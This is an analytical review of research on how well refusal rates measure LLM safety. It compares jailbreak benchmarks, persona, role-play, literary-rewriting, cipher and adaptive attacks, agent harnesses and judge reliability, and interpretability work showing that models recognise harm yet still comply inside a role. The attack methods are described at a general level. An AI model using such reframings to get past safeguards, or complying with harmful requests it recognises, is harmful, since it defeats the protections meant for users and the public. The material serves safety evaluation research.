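The two tests used different requests, and a content filter on Anthropic's service produced the Claude refusals in RefusalBench, so the columns aren't a controlled comparison. Even so, someone choosing between these models by their refusal rates would have had no reason to expect such a difference. The difference is the best evidence that a near-perfect score on direct requests can overstate one model's safety much more than another's.

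The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for the 55% figure. Three language models judged the answers, with instructions to mark an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. That rule probably inflates the rate more for rewritten prompts than for plain ones, because a long interpretation of a strange text is harder to classify than a short refusal. The judges also saw only the answer, so they couldn't check whether it gave what the original request had asked for. All three judges were among the models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, had also rewritten the prompts.

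Some of the "unsafe" answers may not have been harmful. Four of the 15 hazard categories cover specialised advice, and the highest rate, 68.99%, was for advice about elections. MLCommons' standard allows full answers on such topics as long as the model includes a disclaimer. But the gap doesn't depend on those categories, since the rate for rewritten prompts about violent crime was 60.25%.

### A smaller gap from the same collection

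MLCommons ran its own test on requests from the same collection and found a far smaller effect. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They sent each one to eight open-weight models, first as written and then modified with published jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%.

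Several choices help explain the difference. The experiment used only requests that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 models in an earlier screening, which tends to raise the rate for plain requests and leaves less room for an increase. The average also includes methods that have very little effect. Role-play and template methods produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with only 12.0% to 14.9% for methods that encode the request or slightly disturb its text. A tester looking only at role-play would have reported a gap of about 25 points from the same experiment.

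The gap was largest for the hazards the models handled best when asked directly. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. For sexual content, which had the highest baseline, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. If this pattern holds generally, direct-request tests overstate safety most on the topics where models appear safest.

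Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues could not tell why. The models may have recognised the form of a known attack and refused it, or failed to understand the altered request.

Gemma 4 31B gave unsafe answers to 68.4% of the rewritten prompts in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark. GPT-OSS 120B did so for 55.6%, but its unsafe rate rose by only 3.3 points in the MLCommons test. So the same model can look fragile or robust depending on which reframings the testers chose and how strictly the judge marked the answers. Neither a small gap in one paired test nor a good refusal rate is a general measure of safety.

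The MLCommons judge was also unreliable. Compared with human labels, it flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and passed 16.4% of unsafe ones. With those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, but it flagged only 18.65% of the answers under attack. Its false alarm rate must have been lower there, but it is unclear by how much, and an error of a few points is large relative to a gap of 7.57 points.

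The two benchmarks lead to quite different conclusions about how much a direct-request test leaves out. Reframed requests account for most of the harmful answers once their share of all ill-intended requests, *w*, satisfies

$$w > \frac{p_{\text{direct}}}{p_{\text{direct}} + p_{\text{reframed}}}$$

where each *p* is the rate of harmful answers to that form of request. With the rates from Galisai and colleagues, the threshold is 3.84 / (3.84 + 55.14), or about 6.5%. With the MLCommons averages it is about 37%. On the first estimate, the direct test misses most of the harm even if only one ill-intended user in fifteen reframes a request. On the second, more than a third of them would have to do so.

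### The same request with different software around it

A model's behaviour can also change when the request stays the same. In an October 2026 study, Lee and colleagues compared four OpenAI models on their own and inside five scientific agent harnesses. All 50 requests openly asked for chemical changes that would make a compound more harmful.

The team tried the requests in four ways: as written, inside a scientific role-play, in a rewording known from earlier research, and through an adaptive attack, in which a program revises its attempts based on the model's answers. Even the results for the models on their own show how little a refusal rate can reveal. The last four columns of the table below give the share of requests that drew a harmful answer at least once in three attempts.

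| Model, no harness | Refusal rate, direct | Harmful, direct | Harmful, role-play | Harmful, reworded | Harmful, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 2% | 12% | 16% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 4% | 20% | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.3% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 10% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 46.0% | 4% | 4% | 16% | 2% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest refusal rate of the four models, and GPT-6-Luna had by far the lowest. But under the adaptive attack, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 28 of the 50 requests and GPT-6-Luna to one. The team ran the adaptive attack only once per model, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The refusal rate therefore overstated the safety of GPT-5.2 and understated that of GPT-6-Luna.

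In the role-play column, assigning a role still made harmful answers more common in three of the four models, but by 8 to 16 points, compared with 36 to 60 points for the models that Shah and colleagues tested in the 2023 persona experiment. Better training may partly explain the smaller increase. The test may also have contributed, since Lee and colleagues used openly harmful requests and did not generate many personas to suit each topic.

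A model's refusals and harmful answers can rise together. Rewording the requests raised GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate from 46% to 54%, but it also raised the share of requests that drew a harmful answer from 4% to 16%. A tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that the model had become safer.

Adding a harness changed the results again. GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of direct requests on its own, 20% inside a harness called ChemToolAgent and 24% inside one called Biomni. DrugAgent, the harness that had raised GPT-5.2's figure to 72%, raised GPT-5.5's from 4% to 50% and lowered its refusal rate from 94.0% to 39.3%. But fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. Inside DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while its share of harmful answers stayed at 4%.

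The contrast was sharpest for the adaptive attack, which succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the model was inside a harness. Another harness, CACTUS, had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2. It lowered the attack's success rate from 56% to 36% and raised the model's refusal rate from 10% to 40%.

Lee and colleagues looked for an explanation but did not find one, and scientific ability does not account for the pattern. On a set of hard science questions, ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 62% to 68% and STELLA raised it to 76%, but of the two, only ChemToolAgent made harmful answers to direct requests more common. DrugAgent cut accuracy to 28% and increased harm the most. Switching off tools or memory in two of the harnesses changed the success of the adaptive attack by at most six points, far less than adding the harness did. For now, the only way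 to learn how a harness affects refusals is to test the model inside it.

### Is a reworded request still the same request?

Defenders of refusal rates can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that a covertly worded request may differ in substance from the direct one, and that an honest person might well make it. If a model can't tell whether the user means harm, helping may be the right choice, and a lower refusal rate then reflects good judgement rather than the hidden danger critics see.

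*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stopped refusing when researchers rewrote the refused requests to ask for an explanation instead of instructions. An explanation is usually less dangerous than instructions, so a model that answers the rewritten request has not necessarily failed.

In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) found something similar with a milder kind of harm. Kanke asked four models to write misleading arguments, such as attacks on an opponent's character, in response to the same 80 claims under seven framings. When asked for teaching examples, no model refused more than 0.6% of the time, but 89.2% to 99.1% of the answers, depending on the model, named the trick they were demonstrating. A labelled argument is much less useful to a propagandist than an unlabelled one, and a test that recorded only refusals would have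 missed the difference.

Kanke's results also show that a model can refuse a plain request less often than one that states a harmful purpose. GPT-5.5 refused 32.8% of requests that gave no purpose and 99.9% of those that declared an intention to manipulate people. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 37.6% and 66.2%. The other two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, refused almost nothing under any framing. At least some models, then, respond to the purpose a user states, as the defenders would hope. This is also a weakness if a user with bad intentions can state a good purpose just as easily.

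The ambiguity objection is weaker against SciIntBench. Three people labelled a sample of 1,000 answers as refusing or helping with misconduct. If the covert requests were ambiguous, the labellers should often have disagreed. On the most covert version, they were unanimous 94.0% of the time, and the main automated judge matched their majority view on 96.5% of answers. On the handwritten concealed version, they were unanimous only 77.2% of the time and the judge matched them on 77.7%, so the 45.4% refusal rate for that version deserves less trust. Even for the most covert version, high agreement doesn't fully settle the matter, because the labellers knew they were looking for misconduct, and it is easy to agree that a model has complied once it has written what the user wanted.

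A better check is to ask the models to judge the requests. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* reports that models still recognised at least 94% of its rewritten requests as misconduct. Some of the rewrites lowered refusal and others raised it, so a failure to recognise misconduct can't explain most of the difference in refusal rates. The models still helped with requests that they could identify as misconduct when asked. However, the study changed a few selected features of each request and did not try to disguise the aim as thoroughly as SciIntBench's most covert wording does.

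The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark has a weaker control on the wording of the request. It relies mainly on the judges scoring the answer, so if a rewritten prompt became so vague that the model gave a harmless reply, that reply should have counted as safe. However, the judges were told to treat doubtful answers as unsafe, which makes this protection less convincing.

Ambiguity explains the results least well in experiments that didn't change the request. Shah and colleagues asked each question in the same words with and without a persona, and the persona, if anything, made the harmful purpose easier to see. In the chemistry study, the direct requests were openly harmful and were identical with and without a harness, so ambiguity can't explain why GPT-5.5 helped so much more often inside DrugAgent.

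## The case that jailbreak scores overstate danger

In most of the experiments above, researchers counted a failure whenever a judge called an answer harmful. They rarely checked whether the answer would have helped anyone carry out the harm. Some researchers think many of these answers are useless, and that jailbreak tests, which were meant to correct refusal rates, therefore overstate the danger.

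A jailbreak is "empty" if it stops a model from refusing but gets no useful help from it. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, examined a published claim that one attack worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. The attack translated requests into a language that few people speak, and its developers had illustrated it with the opening lines of an answer about explosives. Souly and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question three times and read the full answers. All three began much like the published one, but the steps that followed were to make a plan, gather materials, put them together and test the result, with no usable information about explosives.

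Souly and colleagues saw similar results for several other attacks. But the rerun they published in full covers only one question, so it gives no corrected rate to replace the 43%.

### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

To measure usefulness, Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with its own judge. The judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 becomes 0, a rating of 5 becomes 1, and the others fall evenly between. The score is

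$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Here is how it would apply to three invented answers to someone who wants to burgle a house.

| Invented answer | Refused | Specific | Convincing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to help | 1 | not needed | not needed | 0 |
| Says to choose a time when the owners are out, get in and leave quickly | 0 | 2, rescaled to 0.25 | 3, rescaled to 0.50 | 0.375 |
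| Gives a complete and detailed plan | 0 | 5, rescaled to 1.00 | 4, rescaled to 0.75 | 0.875 |

A tester who counts non-refusals would report two successes in three, or 67%, while the average StrongREJECT score is about 0.42. A model could get that average by answering every request poorly or by answering 42% of them perfectly and refusing the rest, so the average isn't the share of attempts that worked. The second kind of model would be more useful to a wrongdoer.

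The judge ignores most warnings and disclaimers, since a reader can skip them, and counts an answer with no specific help as a refusal. When a rating is uncertain, it gives the higher one. An audit from McGill University later used this scoring to compare models through their APIs and consumer apps.

Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but it also means even a perfect score doesn't show that a model gave someone help they couldn't have found elsewhere.

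### How often judges are wrong

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate how much each answer would help a wrongdoer. The answers came from 17 attacks on four models. The researchers included one model with no safety training because few of the attacks worked on the other three. The raters scored 1,361 answers before the $2,500 budget ran out. The researchers took the median rating for each answer, converted it to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared it with the scores from automated judges.

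| Judge | Average difference from human score |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| Model asked whether the answer was a refusal | +0.35 |
| Model asked whether the answer contained a given kind of harmful content | +0.23 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful answers | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 |

The phrase search also ranked attacks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated highest tended to be less useful. StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking.

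The judge that overrated answers by 0.23 is the same type that Shah and colleagues used in the 2023 persona experiment. Their labels suggested that it missed about a third of the harmful answers. Both results can be true, because their labels recorded whether a text contained harmful content, while the raters in the later study assessed how much it would help. The persona rates may therefore undercount harmful texts and still overstate how much help those texts would give.

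More recent comparisons support StrongREJECT's method. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. StrongREJECT matched the human labels on 89.5% of answers in one set and 93.0% in the other. It came second both times to JADES, a newer judge that splits a request into smaller questions and scores each part.

One of those sets contains 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave under eight attacks, none of them refusals. Human labellers judged only 73 of them (22%) to be successful jailbreaks, whereas a tester who counted non-refusals would have reported 100%. The set comes from *JailMeter* (2026), which counts an attack as successful only if the answer captures the harmful aim and is complete, so some of the other 257 answers may have given partial help.

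A judge can make many mistakes and still produce a reasonable total if its errors partly cancel out. When the judge from another test, JailbreakBench, flagged one of these answers as a success, it was right only 64.7% of the time, but it also missed about a quarter of the real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 answers, or 26%, not far from the 22% that humans counted as successes.

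Other judges label far more harmful answers as safe than harmless answers as harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the verdicts of the HarmBench classifier and three small chat models with human labels on 596 answers. The rate a judge reports is the true rate multiplied by the judge's recall and divided by its precision. This reverses the correction for the persona experiment. The last column below is calculated from Gao's figures.

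| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of the answers called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same answers could therefore produce an attack success rate of 53% or 3%. Gao did not tune the instructions to the chat models, and larger models may do much better. Still, a tester who used one of these small models as the judge would have greatly understated the harm.

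Changing the judge can even reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look like the weaker model. In another example, a phrase search found no successes for an attack, while a judge built to screen out false alarms found success rates of up to 43% on GPT models. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and blamed misleading results on the lack of scoring criteria specific to each request.

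### Whether jailbreaks make models less competent

When Souly and colleagues scored 37 attacks with StrongREJECT, most looked weak. Only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. The most effective attacks used another language model to rework the request.

This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can try more than one method. With the best attack for each request, the average score rose to between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three models tested. Some of that increase may come from the judge, since picking the highest of many scores also picks out its mistakes. Even JADES wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed answers among the 330 from *JailMeter*. If a judge with that error rate saw 37 useless answers to one request, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be

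$$1 - (1 - 0.039)^{37} \approx 0.77$$

Errors on similar answers are probably not independent, so the real chance would be lower. These errors also can't explain most of the result, because the best single attack already averaged about 0.74 on each model.

Souly and colleagues suspected that many attacks scored badly because they made the model less competent. To test this, they tried the attacks on a model with no safety training, which would answer harmful requests even without them. They also used the same attacks on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both cases, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals elsewhere tended to produce worse answers. A model that has to follow a strange format or decode a disguised question may have more trouble answering well.

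Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that had known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. They defined the loss as

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

and counted only questions that the model answered. Losses ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request, it lost 91% of that accuracy, which left it with about 8%. Attacks that were equally good at preventing refusals could have very different losses, so an attack success rate says little about the quality of the answers.

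Oddly, this rewriting attack was among the most effective in the StrongREJECT study. Rewriting may do more damage to a mathematics problem, where changing one detail makes the answer wrong, than to a request for a persuasive message. StrongREJECT also rates how convincing an answer is, and a convincing answer can be incorrect.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost no less accuracy under jailbreaks than smaller ones, but newer evidence from Anthropic suggests that more capable models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting.

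| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge related to biological weapons) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
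| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

More than half of Opus 4.6's average loss came from the cloning questions. The jailbroken model still did better on all five tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, including on cloning, where Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.7%. If a developer relies on jailbreaks making a model less useful, the next model may be more capable when jailbroken than the current one is without a jailbreak.

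The loss of competence also depends on the kind of attack. Nineteen of the 28 attacks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Role-play and other attacks without ciphers reduced the performance of every model above Haiku 4.5 by less than 10% on average. The loss of competence is therefore a poor argument against the role-play results that critics of refusal rates emphasise.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and left out attacks in which another model rewrites the question, which caused some of the largest losses in the earlier study. They also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker might. Their results cover one family of models.

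Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more when it has to carry out a long task by itself. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required tools and many steps. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the multiple-choice tests. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks to these tasks only roughly, so a skilled attacker's jailbreaks might lower the score less.

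### Whether the model knew the answer

A jailbreak can't draw out knowledge that a model doesn't have. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that many jailbreak results come from models that make up harmful-sounding material and judges that classify it as genuine. They tested dangerous knowledge, planning ability and the judgement of harm separately, without using jailbreaks to get the answers.

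To test the models' knowledge, researchers turned underground manuals and forum posts about drugs, weapons and financial fraud into exam questions for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen2.5. On open questions, the answers contained only 17% to 28% of the expected key terms. This is a rough measure, because refusals and correct answers in different words both score badly. On true-or-false statements, the models got about 62% to 67% right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

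The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues asked each question three times, with the four options in a different order each time. The models chose correctly all three times on 41% to 62% of the questions, depending on the model and settings. With the most predictable settings, the models were right at least once on 82% to 84% of the questions, which the researchers took as a sign of considerable hidden knowledge. But a model guessing at random would be right at least once on about 58% of the questions (1 − (3/4)³).

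The models did much better at planning. Yan and colleagues wrote 150 harmless tasks with a structure similar to that of 50 harmful ones. For example, a plan to remove pests might resemble a plan to attack people. Another model scored the plans at about 0.85 out of 1 for completeness and 0.7 for logic. If those skills carry over to harmful tasks, a person who already has the missing facts could get real help from a model that lacks them.

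To test judges, the researchers wrote 50 harmful answers based on real information, then gradually replaced the facts with false ones while keeping the malicious tone. They tried five sets of judging instructions on each of four judge models. Once no real facts remained, 13 of the 20 combinations flagged at least 82% of the answers as successful jailbreaks. Four combinations flagged all of the answers, and only one flagged none.

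If a model enthusiastically writes false bomb instructions, its safety training has failed, even though the instructions don't work. It makes sense for a judge to count that answer as a successful jailbreak if the test measures whether the model is willing to help with harmful requests, but not if it measures how dangerous the model's answers are.

Yan and colleagues' findings about knowledge are also likely to become outdated quickly. In a wider comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70% of the weapons questions correctly in all three orders, compared with 20.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. All of these models are now at least a year old.

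### How much the objection changes

These errors are large enough to change some conclusions but not others. In the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, literary rewriting raised unsafe answers from 3.84% to 55.14%. If only 22% of the unsafe answers to rewritten prompts were useful, the share that people found among the 330 non-refusals, the rate would still be about 12%. That is about three times the rate for the original prompts, even if every unsafe answer to those was useful. The gap would disappear only if fewer than one in 14 of the unsafe answers to rewritten prompts were useful.

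The smaller gap in the MLCommons test is less certain. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but the increase would vanish if about 41% of the unsafe answers under attack were empty and none of those given without an attack were.

Discounting empty answers to jailbreaks doesn't make refusal rates more reliable, because refusal rates don't measure usefulness either. A direct-request test that counts refusals records a vague answer and a complete set of instructions as the same failure. This is why GPT-6-Luna's low refusal rate on the chemistry requests made it look more dangerous than it was. If empty answers shouldn't count as successful jailbreaks, judges should assess usefulness in both kinds of test. This may require specialists for technical subjects, and the US Government Accountability Office had experts check answers in its own test.

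As models improve, they may give useful answers to harmful requests that now get empty ones. If a model passes a safety test because it misunderstood the request, its developer needs to repeat the test with each new version.

Some harms don't require technical skill. A racist leaflet can frighten the people it targets even if it is inaccurate, and a message that encourages someone to hurt themselves can do damage without containing any method. Fluent writing is enough, and models rarely lose that ability when they take on a role. In the persona experiment, the highest rates of harmful answers were for xenophobia, disinformation and sexism, where the objection that the model might have got its facts wrong has little force.

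StrongREJECT covers hate, harassment and self-harm, but its formula suits these topics less well than it suits burglary. A blunt message urging a person towards self-harm might get 1 for specificity and 3 for how convincing it is, giving a score of 0.25, below the 0.375 for the vague burglary advice. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024), which found that many apparent jailbreaks were invented nonsense, checks toxicity separately from factual accuracy and from whether the instructions work, so a hateful text can count as harmful whether or not it is true.

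Even for technical requests, a wrong answer can be dangerous. Someone who follows false instructions for mixing chemicals may fail to make what they wanted and still injure themselves or a neighbour. A judge who checks only whether the instructions would have worked would record that answer as harmless.

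## Why a role or a story changes the answer

A model that refuses a plain request but answers the same request inside a role may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused. In the first case, testers can fill the gap in a direct-request test by varying the wording more. In the second, the test misses a whole component of safety, because plain requests do little to test whether the model still refuses once it has recognised harm. "Recognise" here means only that the model processes harmful and harmless requests differently in a way that reflects the harm.

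Refusal rates alone can't show which of the two happened. If we ignore refusals that occur without any recognition of harm, then

$$\text{refusal rate} = r \times c$$

where *r* is the share of harmful requests that the model recognises as harmful and *c* is the share of those that it then refuses. A refusal rate of 98% on plain requests means that *r* and *c* are both at least 98%. Now suppose that the rate falls to 30% inside a role. Recognition may have dropped to 30%, with the model refusing everything it recognised. Or recognition may have stayed at 98%, with the model refusing only about 31% of what it recognised. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that the two failures need opposite remedies. A model that no longer represents the harm needs more or better safety data, while one that represents it without acting on it needs a repair to the way it uses that information.

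### Two early explanations

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak makes these aims conflict. For example, an instruction to stay in character may outweigh the tendency to refuse. The second is that safety training generalises less widely than the model's abilities. A model learns many styles and formats from its training text, but its safety examples cover far fewer of them, so it may be able to follow a request written in a form that it never learned to refuse.

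Later evidence fits both ideas. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that leading models play villains less faithfully than good characters and struggle most with traits such as deceit and manipulation. The paper attributes this to a conflict with safety training. So playing a role faithfully and following safety training do compete, although in this case safety training had the stronger effect.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its training. The internal pattern that separates moral from neutral text formed while the model was still learning to predict text, but the pattern behind refusal formed only in later training. The refusal pattern's similarity to the closest earlier pattern was 0.155, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If refusal is a late addition to a model that already represents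 moral content, it plausibly responds to only part of that content.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) argues that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. A model that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, but it has had little training in stopping once it has started to help. A direct request leaves the model free to open with a refusal, whereas a role may call for a different opening.

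Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the effect of starting refusals with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request." They trained small models on the same safety examples, with and without such an opening before the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests either way. But it properly answered only 39% of the safe questions in XSTEST when trained with the opening, compared with 71% when trained on explanations alone. The opening apparently taught the model to react to alarming words, which a direct-request test would have missed.

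But the stock opening does not seem to explain jailbreaks. On four other test sets, which included jailbreaks, the two versions of Llama complied about equally often, averaging 21% and 20%. A model can begin by explaining the danger instead of apologising, so this result is evidence against the wording of the first sentence as the cause, but not against the broader idea that the start of an answer matters.

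### Measuring recognition and refusal separately

As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result, called a "direction", is the pattern of numbers that distinguishes the two groups.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the model's internal activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last token before the answer, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

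To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were different, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at no. With some jailbreaks, the refusal signal weakened but the harmfulness signal stayed strong.

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) applied this approach to role-play. They took 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They then presented both versions plainly and inside each of four role-play wrappers, texts that set up a role and a scene around the request. Because both versions share the same wrapper, subtracting the result for one from the result for the other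 removes much of the wrapper's own effect.

The researchers kept only the pairs whose harmful version the model had refused when asked directly, because only those refusals could be reversed. They then separated the requests the model stopped refusing inside the wrapper (reversals) from those it still refused (retained refusals). For Llama-3.1-8B and one of the wrappers, 457 AdvBench requests qualified, of which 417 were reversals and 40 were retained refusals. A reversal means only that the model stopped refusing, and some of the resulting answers were harmless or useless.

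Let **r** be the difference between the harmful and harmless versions when the request is plain, and **d** the same difference inside the wrapper. The score for how much of the difference survives is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{r}}$$

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. In an invented two-number example where **r** is (4, 2) and **d** is (3, 1), the score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (4² + 2²) = 14/20 = 0.7.

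Chowdhury and colleagues calculated this score for the tokens of the request and for the tokens just before the answer. These are the averages for AdvBench in the later stages of processing.

| Model | At the request, reversed | At the request, retained | Before the answer, reversed | Before the answer, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
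| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | none retained | 0.07 | none retained |

The score measured at the request was about the same whether or not the model still refused in the role, so a loss of recognition at that point can't explain why the role reversed some refusals and not others. Just before the answer, the score was two to three times higher when the model still refused. The pattern was the same on HarmBench. Scores just before the answer were also low when a role reversed refusals by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and by Qwen3 with its written reasoning switched on.

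Part of the contrast between the two positions arises because these models process text from left to right, so any part of a wrapper that follows the request can't alter the numbers at the request itself. The comparison between reversed and retained refusals is better evidence because it holds the position fixed. Some of the retained groups were tiny, but the gap remained when the researchers left out every wrapper with fewer than 20 retained refusals. Retained refusals had also lost most of the original difference, so the score before the answer doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

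### What the causal tests add

Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the numbers just before the answer to put back the difference that the role-play had removed, without changing the prompt. At the best settings, Llama again refused all the reversed AdvBench requests. With Qwen3, the edit restored nearly all refusals under one wrapper and almost none under another. These results are best cases because the researchers chose the settings using the same requests on which they measured the effect.

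In a stricter experiment, the researchers fixed the settings in advance and tested them on requests not used to choose them. They divided each wrapper into three parts and edited the numbers to counteract one part at a time. With only two of the parts present, this reduced harmful answers by 11 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model and the part, but some edits had almost no effect when the wrapper contained all three.

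These tests show that what happens just before the answer influences refusal, but not that the edits reconnected refusal to the recognition of harm. In one comparison, the edit that restored refusals also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edits may therefore work at least partly by making the models more likely to refuse any request. The researchers didn't edit the numbers at the request, so the evidence about recognition is only correlational.

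The three parts of the wrapper also had a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Averaged over three of the models, 13.9% of plain requests got harmful answers, and adding any one part raised this rate by 4 to 13 percentage points. Adding all three raised it to 80.2%, compared with about 36% if the separate effects had added up. This fits the idea of competing objectives, since each part gives the model another instruction to follow. It is weaker evidence about exactly how the parts interact, because the judge marked about one in six of its verdicts as uncertain.

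Zhong and Li (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They edited two small models internally to give them a compliant character, and the models then refused far less often. When they removed that character's direction at a late stage of processing, Llama's refusal rate returned to 96.8%, almost exactly its normal level, while removing a random direction had no effect. They concluded that the model still computes a refusal but the character blocks its expression. The edit was cruder than a real role-play prompt, and 56% of Llama's answers under it were incoherent or otherwise broken.

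### Other kinds of reframing fail differently

The role-play results do not apply to every jailbreak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewritten request | Suppressed | Active |
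| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona result agrees with the role-play study. The rewriting result is closer to a failure to recognize harm, although a weaker harmfulness signal might be correct if the rewriting made the request milder. Oddly, the model answered while its refusal signal was active, possibly because a single direction doesn't capture every refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 refusal directions and found that the kind of refusal a model gave depended on which direction the researchers strengthened.

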